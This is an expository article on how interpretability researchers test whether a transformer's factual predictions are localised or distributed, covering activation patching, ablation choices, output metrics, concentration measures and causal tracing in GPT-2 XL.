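# Whether a Transformer's Factual Predictions Depend on a Few Places or Many, and How to Tell

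## How a transformer completes a factual sentence, and how researchers intervene on it

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Most current language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of similar layers. Training on very large amounts of text enables them to complete many factual sentences. For example, after "The Space Needle is in downtown", a competent model gives most of the probability to "Seattle". Here, a fact consists of a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (located in) and an object (Seattle).

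The model learns such facts during training, which adjusts a great many numerical weights until the model predicts well but leaves no record of which weights serve which fact. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's output by its internal computations, disagree about how the model produces "Seattle". Some think the prediction depends mostly on a few layers, or even a few neurons, while others think many parts of the network contribute and several of them could produce the answer alone. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a researcher changes some values inside the model while it runs and records what happens to the output.

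### From prompt to probability

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the Space Needle prompt as an example in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A tokenizer might produce seven: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in" and "downtown". The splits vary by model, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Two positions matter most in work on factual recall. The last subject token, "le", completes the subject's name. The final token, "downtown", ends the prompt, and the model predicts the next token from it.

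Each token $i$ starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes which token it is and where it stands in the prompt. Call this $h_i^{(0)}$. Every layer $l$ then adds two more vectors to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The running total $h_i$ is the residual stream at token $i$. The terms $a_i^{(l)}$ and $m_i^{(l)}$ are the outputs of layer $l$'s attention and multilayer perceptron (MLP), respectively. In GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, $h_i$ has 768 entries and there are 12 layers.

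Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. A head computes a weight for the current token and each one before it, then adds a mixture of information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. It has no access to later tokens, so the vector at "le", the last subject token, cannot depend on the relation that follows. That vector is the same whether the prompt continues "is in downtown" or "opened to the public in". Because the prediction comes from the final token, any useful information computed at "le" must still reach "downtown" through attention.

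The MLP works on each token's vector separately. Meng and colleagues write it as

$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,\sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)})\big)$$

where $\gamma$ rescales the vector, $W_{fc}$ maps it to a longer list of numbers, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each of those numbers, and $W_{proj}$ maps the result back to the original length. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, spells out what one neuron contributes: it multiplies its input $z$ by a fixed row of weights $w_u$, passes the result through the nonlinearity $\phi$, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector $c_u$ to the stream, so its contribution is $\phi(w_u \cdot z)\,c_u$. The MLP's output is simply the sum over its neurons. GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them per layer and 36,864 in all.

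Layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so an early contribution stays available to all later components. For this reason, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the stream as a shared communication channel. This design also makes cause and effect hard to trace. A change at layer 3 reaches the output both directly and through every later head and MLP that takes the changed vector as input. The order within a layer also matters. In GPT-2, the MLP receives the stream after attention has added to it, so a change to the attention output also alters the same layer's MLP. In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP work in parallel from the same input, so a change to the attention output does not affect that layer's MLP.

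After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix, the unembedding, which gives a score $z_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Say that "Seattle" comes out at 0.80.

### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

A vector can hold information that no later layer uses, so researchers have to intervene to find out which vectors affect the prediction. In activation patching, they copy an activation (any value computed inside the model, from a whole vector down to one neuron's output) from one run into another. The basic experiment has three runs, described below with invented probabilities.

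1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researcher stores all its activations. "Seattle" gets 0.80.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher spoils the subject and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. "Seattle" falls to 0.10.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but at one site the researcher overwrites the corrupted activation with the stored clean one. A site is any place one can intervene on, for instance the output of the layer-6 MLP at "le". Everything after it computes as usual. "Seattle" rises to 0.45.

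The recovered share is the part of the lost probability that the patch brings back:

$$\frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{0.45 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.50$$

Meng and colleagues call the numerator the site's indirect effect and the denominator the total effect. They average each over many facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) multiplies the ratio by 100, so 100 means full recovery. Repeating the third run for every layer and token gives a map of the model, with bright spots where a patch recovers a lot.

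Shares from different sites need not add up to 1, so a share of 0.50 does not mean that the site holds half the fact. Two shares are 1 by construction. Restoring the starting vectors of all the subject's tokens undoes the corruption, and restoring the final token's vector after the last layer restores the original prediction, which is computed from that vector. The share also depends on what the researcher copies, because the residual stream at layer 6 contains everything that the first six layers have accumulated at that token, while the MLP's output at layer 6 contains only what that MLP added.

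Researchers usually spoil the subject in one of two ways. Meng and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the starting vectors of its tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of such vectors. Others swap in a different subject of the same length. For example, "The Royal Ontario Museum is in downtown" replaces three tokens with three and changes the answer to "Toronto". A swap also lets the researcher choose what to trace. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" picks out the sites that handle the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" picks out those that register the language. Sites that do the same thing in both prompts show no effect, however much the answer depends on them.

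Adding noise can disrupt the mechanism researchers are trying to study, a problem that a swap mostly avoids. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the answer from earlier in the sentence, and on clean prompts they gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When a name was swapped, the heads kept the same pattern with the two names' roles exchanged. Noise split their attention, with 0.26 going to one name and 0.21 to the other, so it had disrupted the copying mechanism as well as the information. On this evidence, which they call tentative, Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever a suitable one exists. Researchers still use noise, including in the 2026 work on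 masked diffusion models.

### Restoration and removal

The patched run above is a restoration, also called denoising. The researcher puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that site is enough to bring the answer back. In a removal, the researcher instead overwrites one activation in the clean run with something uninformative and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. This tests whether the site is necessary for the answer. Removal is called ablation, or noising when the replacement comes from a corrupted run.

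Restoring and removing the same site can give results that seem to disagree. Suppose that removing the layer-6 MLP output lowers the probability of "Seattle" only from 0.80 to 0.76, although restoring it had recovered half the loss. Both results can be correct if another site can supply the same information. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates. If a later component needs input from A *or* B, restoring either one recovers the answer, and removing only one has no effect. If it needs A *and* B, restoring only one has no effect, and removing only one breaks the answer. A researcher who runs only one kind of experiment will therefore miss parts of the mechanism. Which parts they miss depends on how the components are connected, which nobody knows in advance.

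Papers on activation patching do not always make clear in which direction they copy values. Zhang and Nanda define the method as copying clean values into a corrupted run, while Li and Subramani define it as copying corrupted values into a clean run. The term "causal tracing" is also ambiguous, since some writers use it for the noise-based method of Meng and colleagues and others use it for restoration in general.

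### What to write in place of a removed activation

Later layers take a vector of fixed length as input, so a researcher cannot just leave a gap. Something has to go in. If $A(x)$ is a component's output on prompt $x$, then three replacements cover most of the literature, in the definitions of Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*:

| Replacement | What goes in | What it leaves behind |
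|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | nothing from the component |
| Mean | the average of $A$ over a set of prompts | whatever those prompts have in common |
| Another prompt | $A(x')$ for a different prompt $x'$ | what the two prompts share, plus details of $x'$ |

Replacing a component's output with zeros is often not a neutral way to remove it. If the output always lies near some vector far from zero, all the later layers have been trained on a stream that includes this vector, and removing it gives them an input they have never had. How much this matters varies by model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports a test on grammar in which the researchers replaced the outputs of the same neurons with zeros and then with a mean. The drops in accuracy from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more in five models, including Llama and Mistral, but at only 0.541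 in GPT-2. The means were almost zero in the five models, so the two replacements were nearly the same, while GPT-2's means are often well away from zero. The GPT-2 result deserves some weight because much of the older work on factual recall used GPT-2 models.

The mean and a value from another prompt both stay closer to ordinary activations. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that they also have the advantage of deleting only what varies between prompts. If every prompt in the set has the form "… is in downtown", the mean keeps the information that a city should come next but loses which city. However, the mean of many real activations may not resemble any of them. A value from the museum prompt is an activation that the model actually produces, but it does not match the rest of the run, because it carries "Toronto" while every other site carries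 "Space Needle".

Li and Janson distinguish two effects of replacing a component's output. Replacement deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure, and it may also "spoof" later layers by inserting information that is false or inconsistent with the rest. To estimate the second effect, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. For the median head or MLP block of GPT-2 small, on the same kind of name-completion sentences, this constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the mean, and 18% as much as a value from a random other prompt. The best constant contains no more information about the prompt than the other replacements do, so the extra damage they cause is all spoofing. By this estimate, the replacement value itself produced about nine tenths of a component's apparent importance under zero replacement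 and two thirds under the mean. These results cover one old model and one task, but the effects are large enough that any single removal score is hard to trust as a measure of importance.

Restoration has the same problem, because it also mixes values from two runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a short geometric proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations that occur naturally fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Patching the first coordinate of the activation $(r, 0)$ into the activation $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. The argument extends to every shape except a box aligned with the axes.

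An activation can leave its natural range without harm. If the change $v$ lies in a direction that the next weight matrix ignores, so that $Wv = 0$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$ and nothing downstream changes. The danger is a patch that gets the right answer through a pathway the model never normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for such cases by holding later neurons within their usual ranges and checking whether the patched answer remained. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside those ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting, a grammar task where they deliberately kept an optimised search away from the directions that normally carry the answer. These results are fairly reassuring about ordinary patches in the older models. But the tasks were grammar, pronouns and name completion,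 not facts, and the check is unreliable when each neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unusual.

### Probability and logit difference

The researcher also has to choose what to measure. The recovered share above used the probability of the right answer. The main alternative is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. By the softmax formula it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

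$$z_{\text{Seattle}} - z_{\text{Toronto}} = \ln \frac{P(\text{Seattle})}{P(\text{Toronto})}$$

With the museum prompt as the corrupted run, restoring site A raises the logit of "Seattle" by 2, and restoring site B lowers the logit of "Toronto" by 3. Neither changes any other logit. These numbers are also invented. They are consistent with the earlier example, and site A corresponds to the layer-6 MLP in that example.

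| Run | P(Seattle) | P(Toronto) | P(all else) | Logit difference | Share by probability | Share by logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 3.69 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −1.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Site A restored | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Site B restored | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 1.21 | 0.19 | 0.55 |

Site A matters more than twice as much as site B when measured by probability, but site B ranks first when measured by logit difference. This is because the logit difference rises when the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the right answer's logit stays the same, and restoring B mostly stops the model from answering "Toronto" without making "Seattle" likely. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that merely damages the model can score well in this way.

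Probability has defects too. Adding 2 to the logit for "Seattle" raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.45, but would raise it from 0.001 to only 0.007, so a site's score depends heavily on the rest of the model's computation. Probability also cannot fall below zero, which hides components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda found that it missed one such head in GPT-2 small because the swap had already lowered the right name's probability to 0.03, leaving almost no room for a further drop.

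The reversal also happens in real models. Zhang and Nanda added noise to the subject in GPT-2 XL, restored MLP outputs five layers at a time, and added up the effects at each token. The last subject token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle subject tokens by probability but 0.77 times by logit difference, so the choice of measure alone changed which part of the subject's name looked more important. Zhang and Nanda generally prefer logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. The latter pair also suggest computing several measures, which takes little extra work, and checking the separate logits to see whether the right answer's logit rose or the wrong answer's fell.

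### Why the location matters in practice

Someone who maintains a language model may want to check what it will answer about a fact, correct an outdated answer, or erase a fact such as a person's home address. All three are far easier if the fact depends on one known part of the model. Meng and colleagues based their editing method on that premise, and used it to change the weights of a single MLP so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris.

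If several parts can each supply the answer, reading only one may miss what the others would produce. A correction at one site may fail when the question is reworded, and an address that seems to have been erased may reappear when another component compensates. An intervention may also disrupt other predictions, because the model may use the same part for much else. Li and Subramani removed sets of heads and MLP blocks from five models on six tasks. With one of their two methods for choosing the sets, removing a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the sets chosen for other tasks. With the other method, the gap was 5.4 points. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but they overlapped little between examples of the same task.

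## What "localised" and "distributed" can mean

Li and Subramani's sets of neurons overlapped very little between examples, so someone who studies a single example could reasonably call the mechanism localised, and someone who studies the whole task could call it distributed, even if they agree on every measurement. Some of the disagreement about factual recall is of this kind. To make either claim precise, a researcher has to specify the unit, what is being located, and which prompts the claim covers.

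### The unit, the thing located and the prompts

In the Space Needle prompt, suppose that all the processing of the subject that matters for recall happens at "le", the last subject token, where the MLPs of six layers contribute equally. Recall is then concentrated in one token position but spread across six layers. If instead only one MLP contributes, and its 3,072 neurons contribute equally, recall is concentrated in one layer but spread across many neurons. Coarser units tend to make recall look more localised, because merging two sites into one can reduce the number that matter but can't increase it. Two studies that use different units can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

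A site may also be sufficient only because of what earlier sites have passed to it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's clean value brings the answer back, because that value already reflects the head's output. But removing either the head or the neuron breaks the answer.

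Researchers can try to locate the weights that store a fact, the activations that contain information about it, or the computation that uses this information. Suppose that the layer-6 MLP adds a vector for "Seattle" to the stream at "le". The vector usually stays there through all later layers, so a probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations) could find the city at every layer from 6 upwards. If one attention head in layer 9 copies the city to the final token, what remains at "le" afterwards has no effect on the answer. The weights are then in one layer, the information is in many, and the model uses it through one head. Activation patching tests only where the model uses the information. Researchers need separate experiments to find out whether it also identifies the best weights to edit.

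The result also depends on which effect the researcher wants to explain. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small model that continues a numbered list with "4". Earlier work had traced this partly to a feature in layer 3, a pattern of activation that promotes the next item in a sequence, but had found nothing that activates it. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output, and found a chain leading from features that detect particular numbers, through lists of numbers, to increasing sequences. A search that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the final output can miss such a chain.

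A claim that recall is localised or distributed may cover one wording of a fact, all wordings of that fact, or all facts. For example, every fact about a landmark might pass through the MLPs at the last subject token, with each fact relying on different neurons there. Recall would then have a common stage, but correcting a single fact would still require finding its neurons.

### Four toy models

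Suppose the output scores 6 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Each site has the value 1 when its activation is clean and 0 when a researcher has corrupted or removed it. The table gives four simple rules for computing the score from these values, with the result of each experiment.

| Model | Score | Restore one site (start at 0) | Remove one site (start at 6) | Remove two sites (start at 6) |
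|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site | $6a$ | 6 | 0 | – |
| Six additive sites | $a_1 + \dots + a_6$ | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Two redundant sites | $6\max(a,b)$ | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Two jointly needed sites | $6\min(a,b)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two models, restoring a site adds as much as removing it takes away, so restoration and removal agree. The last two models are Heimersheim and Nanda's OR and AND gates. Removing one site at a time misses the redundant sites in the OR gate, and restoring one site at a time misses the sites that are needed together in the AND gate.

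Neither experiment is enough on its own to identify the model. Suppose that A feeds B, and only B feeds the output. Restoring either site recovers the full 6, as with redundant sites, and removing either takes the score to 0, as with jointly needed sites, so it takes both results to recognise the chain. Averaging the two results would hide the difference between redundant and jointly needed sites, because the average of a site's restoration and removal effects is 3 in both models.

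Ordinary transformer parts can produce these patterns. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer transformer in which two attention heads each output 1 unless removed. Let $x$ be the sum of the two outputs, and let ReLU be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Their AND gate, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, gives 1 only if both heads are present, while their OR gate, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, gives 1 if at least one is. For the additive case, which they call an ADDER gate, they raised one head's output to 1.5 and used $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which gives 1, 1.5 or 2.5 depending on which heads are present.

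Chen and colleagues then ran three automated methods for finding important connections on this toy transformer. With removal, all three methods found both heads in the AND and ADDER versions. In the OR version, two methods found only one of the heads, and which one depended on the order of the search or on its starting values. The third found neither. With restoration, the results for AND and OR were reversed.

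They also applied this logic to GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. If only removal found a connection between two components, they labelled it AND. If only restoration found it, they labelled it OR, and if both did, ADDER. As a check, they removed one or two connections into the same component:

- For AND, removing two did about as much damage as removing one.
- For OR, removing one changed little.
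- For ADDER, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

This check is partly circular, since the labels come from the same kinds of intervention. It also relies on the assumption that both searches should keep the same number of connections. If the removal search keeps too many, some ADDER connections are mislabelled AND. ADDER gates contributed most to the output, but Chen and colleagues tested name completion, number comparison and grammar, not factual recall.

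Philosophers call the redundant case overdetermination. *Representation in large language models* (2025) defines it as an event having several causes that are each sufficient, and says it is ubiquitous in neural networks. Mueller gives the standard example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have shattered if either child had not thrown, so by the removal test neither child broke it. Mueller wrote in 2024 that redundancy in a loose sense is common, but that nobody had shown exact, simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Researchers had instead found backup components, which compensate only after another component fails (a form of self-repair). In other cases, several causes of the same output usually each add something, so removing them one at a time can detect them. The OR connections that Chen and colleagues reported in 2025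 are closer to exact redundancy, though in a small model.

### Measures of concentration

Most real results lie somewhere between one site and many equal ones, so it helps to have a number. Divide each site's effect by the sum of all the effects, which gives shares $p_i$ that, unlike recovered shares, always add up to 1. The effective number of sites is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

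One way to measure how widely an effect is distributed is to square each site's share of it, add the squares, and divide 1 by the sum. The result is 1 if one site has the whole effect and $n$ if $n$ sites have equal effects. Shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 give $1/(0.36+0.04+0.01+0.01) = 1/0.42$, or about 2.4.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, is 0 when all sites have equal effects and approaches 1 when one site out of very many has everything. If $p_1$ is the smallest share and $p_n$ the largest, then

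$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,p_i$$

The same four shares have a Gini coefficient of 0.4. Unlike the effective number, the Gini coefficient depends on how many sites with no effect the researcher counts. Adding eight such layers doubles it to 0.8 but leaves the effective number at 2.4. A Gini coefficient for 36,864 neurons is therefore not comparable with one for 12 layers.

Another measure is the smallest number of sites that, when restored together, recover 90% of the gap. This is the most direct measure because it does not assume that the sites' effects add up. It also takes the most computation, since even 12 layers form 4,095 non-empty sets and each additional site roughly doubles that number. A faster search adds one site at a time, keeping whichever helps most, but it can miss two sites that help only when restored together.

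| Model | Effective number, by restoration | Effective number, by removal | Fewest sites for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Six additive sites | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Two redundant sites | 2 | undefined | 1 |
| Two jointly needed sites | undefined | 2 | 2 |

The undefined entries have no total to divide by, because every single-site effect is zero. In the redundant model, the effective number by restoration is 2, which is the number of sites that can supply the answer, although the model needs only one of them. The 90% threshold is also arbitrary. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest considering the whole trade-off between a circuit's size and the performance it recovers, and they regard 80% recovery from 1% of the components as more impressive than 90% from 10%.

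All three measures can mislead when some sites lower the right answer's score. Suppose three additive sites have effects of +6, +6 and −6, giving a clean score of 6. Their shares are 1, 1 and −1, so the effective number is one third, which makes no sense as a count of sites, and the Gini coefficient is 1.33, above its normal maximum. A single positive site recovers 100% of the gap, so the search for the fewest sites stops there and misses both the other positive site and the negative one.

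Taking absolute values gives a sensible effective number of 3, but hides the fact that some effects oppose others. Reporting positive and negative effects separately is more informative. Heimersheim and Nanda mention another option from the literature, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and penalises a departure from the clean output in either direction. However, it also picks up changes unrelated to the answer, and they consider the problem of negative components unsolved.

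### Additive mechanisms in factual recall

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found something close to the additive model in real factual recall. They studied Pythia-2.8b on 106 handwritten prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations. They kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens. The right answer was usually the most likely token.

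Their method, direct logit attribution, relies on the residual stream being a sum. Apart from a rescaling step, the unembedding turns that sum into logits linearly, so multiplying one component's output by the unembedding gives that component's direct contribution to every logit. Chughtai and colleagues also split each attention head's contribution by token. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, $\sum_k \alpha_k v_k$, where $\alpha_k$ is the attention weight on token $k$ and $v_k$ is the vector that the head takes from it. If $u_t$ is the unembedding vector for answer $t$, token $k$ contributes $\alpha_k\,(u_t \cdot v_k)$ to that answer's logit. This let them measure separately how much of a head's contribution came from the subject and how much came from the relation.

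They found four mechanisms that act at the final token:

- **Subject heads** draw at least ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. They promote facts about the subject whether or not the prompt asks for them. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some still promote "basketball".
- **Relation heads** have the opposite ratio. They promote many possible answers of the right type, such as countries, without favouring the correct one.
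- **Mixed heads** take substantial contributions from both.
- **MLPs** also promote many answers of the right type.

For the Colosseum, subject heads promote both "Italy" and "Rome", while relation heads promote "Italy" along with many other countries. "Italy" gets support from both kinds of head and ranks first. The next two predictions also fit this account. "Albania", a country unconnected to the Colosseum, ranks second, and "Rome", the Colosseum's city rather than its country, ranks third.

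Chughtai and colleagues estimated how much each mechanism contributes to the right answer's logit, measured relative to the average logit. Subject heads contributed 18%, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. After correcting for rounding, these shares give an effective number of about 3.9 out of a possible 4. But each of these four classes combines many heads or layers, so the figure does not show how many individual sites matter. They also left out several components that lower the right answer's logit, which avoids negative shares but makes the account of the final logit incomplete.

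Their definition of "additive" is narrower than the one in the six-site toy model. It requires the contributions to differ in kind, so two identical components do not count. Their example is a network that recognises multiples of 6. One part adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the network answers yes if the total exceeds 1.5. The score is additive, but a yes requires both parts. The same can happen with facts, so the choice of output measure can make an additive mechanism look like one of the other models. If six sites add 1 each and the right answer ranks first only when the total exceeds 5.5, every site seems indispensable. If the threshold is 3, removing any one site seems to make no difference.

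As a further test, Chughtai and colleagues removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the logits and left its effects on later components intact, to limit self-repair. The model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts the right answer, rose in every case they reported, but by very different amounts:

| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
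| Plays the sport of | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Is in the country of | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

The evidence applies mainly to the last stage of recall. Direct attribution leaves out any effect a component has through other components, so an early MLP that supplies "Italy" at the last subject token may score zero, while the head that later copies it scores high. The findings are therefore compatible with either concentrated or spread retrieval at the subject. The prompts are also few and mostly about simple categories such as countries and sports. Chughtai and colleagues found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b, but the division between types was less clean in Pythia-6.9b, the largest of the three. There, a relation head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David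 Beckham, because information about the player had already reached the relation tokens.

### Averages over many facts

The four mechanisms contribute almost equally across the whole dataset, but not for each relation. In an extreme case, averaging can make a concentrated mechanism look completely spread. Suppose that each of ten facts depends entirely on a different one of ten layers. Restoring layer 1 recovers everything for the first fact and nothing for the other nine, so its average recovered share is 0.1. The same holds for every other layer:

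$$\bar{s}_l = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{f=1}^{10} s_{f,l} = \frac{1 + 9 \times 0}{10} = 0.1$$

Here $s_{f,l}$ is the recovered share for fact $f$ at layer $l$. The averaged profile is flat and its effective number is 10, although each fact's effective number is 1. Ten facts that each had equal shares at all ten layers would give the same average.

A researcher can distinguish the two cases only by computing the concentration for each fact before averaging. This takes more careful measurement, because single profiles are noisier than averages. The flat average is still useful to someone who wants one layer that serves all ten facts, because it shows that there is none, but it does not show how the model recalls any one of them.

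### When no single layer restores the answer

If a researcher restores each layer in turn and none of them brings the answer back, the mechanism supporting the answer may be made of many small contributions, or it may be localised but missed by the method. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) reports a null result of this kind and states that its data cannot distinguish between the two.

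Marín wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, such as whether a patient on warfarin should take aspirin or acetaminophen. Each had a right and a wrong answer, both meant to be one token long. Marín ran each model on every question twice, once with the right answer appended and once with the wrong one. Marín then copied the residual stream from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, and measured what share of the right token's logit this recovered. In LLaMA-2 13B the mean share was about 0 at all depths. In Mistral 7B it was 0.21 in the middle layers and 0.16 in the late ones. The standard deviations were close to 1.

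The inference holds only if the patch could have restored the answer, and there is reason to doubt that it could. If two runs differ only in their last token, all earlier tokens have identical activations, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Copying the whole stream at the last token therefore makes the rest of the wrong run identical to the right run, so the recovered share should be 1 at every layer. A mean near 0 suggests either that the patch was faulty or that the runs differed in more than one token, as they would with some of the sentence-long answers the paper gives as examples. Marín instead treats full recovery at every layer, including the first, as one reason to exclude a third model, StableLM-2 1.6B. That result may also be faulty, since the model's mean share reached 1.38 on one group of questions.

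Even if the patch worked, it could affect individual questions when its average effect was zero. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it might help strongly on some questions and do equal harm on others. Different questions might also depend on different layers, as in the example of the ten facts, and then no layer would have a large average effect.

A null result for each individual question doesn't imply that many sites contribute, either. If a prediction needs two MLPs jointly, restoring either output alone does nothing, even though only two sites are involved. Two additive sites worth 3 points each would also both fail a 90% threshold. Restoring the full residual stream at one token above both MLPs would recover the pair's effect if both act at that token, but not if they act at different tokens.

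The inference also fails for one sense of "distributed", in which several places can each supply the answer on their own. If two sites are redundant in this way, restoring either one brings the answer back in full, so a valid null result would count against this kind of distribution.

Finally, the experiment has to test the computation in question. Marín's patches test what happens once an answer is already in the prompt, which may differ from how a model retrieves "Seattle". Even there, a low logit for the right token could mean that the model rejects the wrong answer or merely conforms to the token it has been given. Marín proposes a third run with an unrelated token to distinguish these explanations. In the six models where the measurement worked, probes distinguished the right run from the wrong one with a peak accuracy of 74–85%, mostly at intermediate depth. This shows that the activations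 contained information about the difference, but not that the model used it to choose an answer.

A null result would be more convincing if the researcher first ran the same code on a case where restoration must succeed, such as restoring the starting vectors of all the tokens that differ. If the recovered share there is 1, the next step is to restore more than one site at a time. Marín suggests restoring groups of consecutive layers. Restoring pairs of sites at different tokens would cover sites that are needed together but that these groups miss.

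## Restoring activations: which sites are enough to bring the answer back

The view that factual recall is localised comes mostly from one set of restoration experiments, called causal tracing, that Meng and colleagues published in 2022. Other researchers have since repeated these experiments with different corruptions, measures and models. The broad pattern has held up fairly well, but the evidence for a narrow location was weak from the start.

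### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL, the main model in these experiments, has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. To find facts it knew, Meng and colleagues let it continue factual prompts and kept the texts in which it named the right object before any other capitalised word. They sampled 1,000 of these texts and cut each one off just before the object. The model usually got these facts right without much confidence, giving the right object an average probability of 27.0%. Adding Gaussian noise to the subject's tokens, with ten draws per prompt, lowered the average to 8.5%. They report this drop, which they call the total effect, as 18.6 percentage points.

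They then restored the residual stream one vector at a time, for every token and every layer. Averaged over the 1,000 facts, restoration had a strong effect in two areas. The late site, as it became known, was at the final token in the last layers, where a strong effect is unavoidable. The early site was at the last subject token in the middle layers, and nobody had reported it before. Its effect peaked at layer 15 (counting from 0), where restoring a single vector recovered 8.7 percentage points. Elsewhere they report an average probability of 15.0% after this restoration, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points, so the share of the lost probability recovered is somewhere between 35% and 47%. The best layer also varies between facts, so restoring one vector can recover more for a single fact than these averages suggest.

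To separate the two components, they repeated the experiment with only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs.

| What they restored | Where | Gain in points | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual vector | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 | 9% |
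| Attention outputs | Final token, around layer 32 | 8.0 | 43% |

Restoring the MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered about four times as much of the answer's probability as restoring the attention outputs there. Restoring the attention outputs at the final token recovered more than either, but the early site, at the last subject token, became famous because it was a surprise.

### Freezing the later MLPs

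A clean vector at layer 5 could bring the answer back for two reasons. It might already contain the information that the final token needs, or it might only identify the subject, leaving later MLPs to supply the rest. Meng and colleagues separated these possibilities with a modified restoration:

1. They ran the corrupted prompt and stored the output of every MLP at the last subject token.
2. They restored the clean residual vector at layer $l$ of that token, as before, but held all later MLPs at the token to their stored corrupted outputs.
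3. They compared the recovery with that of an ordinary restoration, in which the later MLPs respond to the clean vector.

With the MLPs frozen, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. This suggests that the vector at a low layer mainly identifies the subject, and that the MLPs in the middle layers add what the final token later uses. Freezing attention instead of the MLPs produced no similar change.

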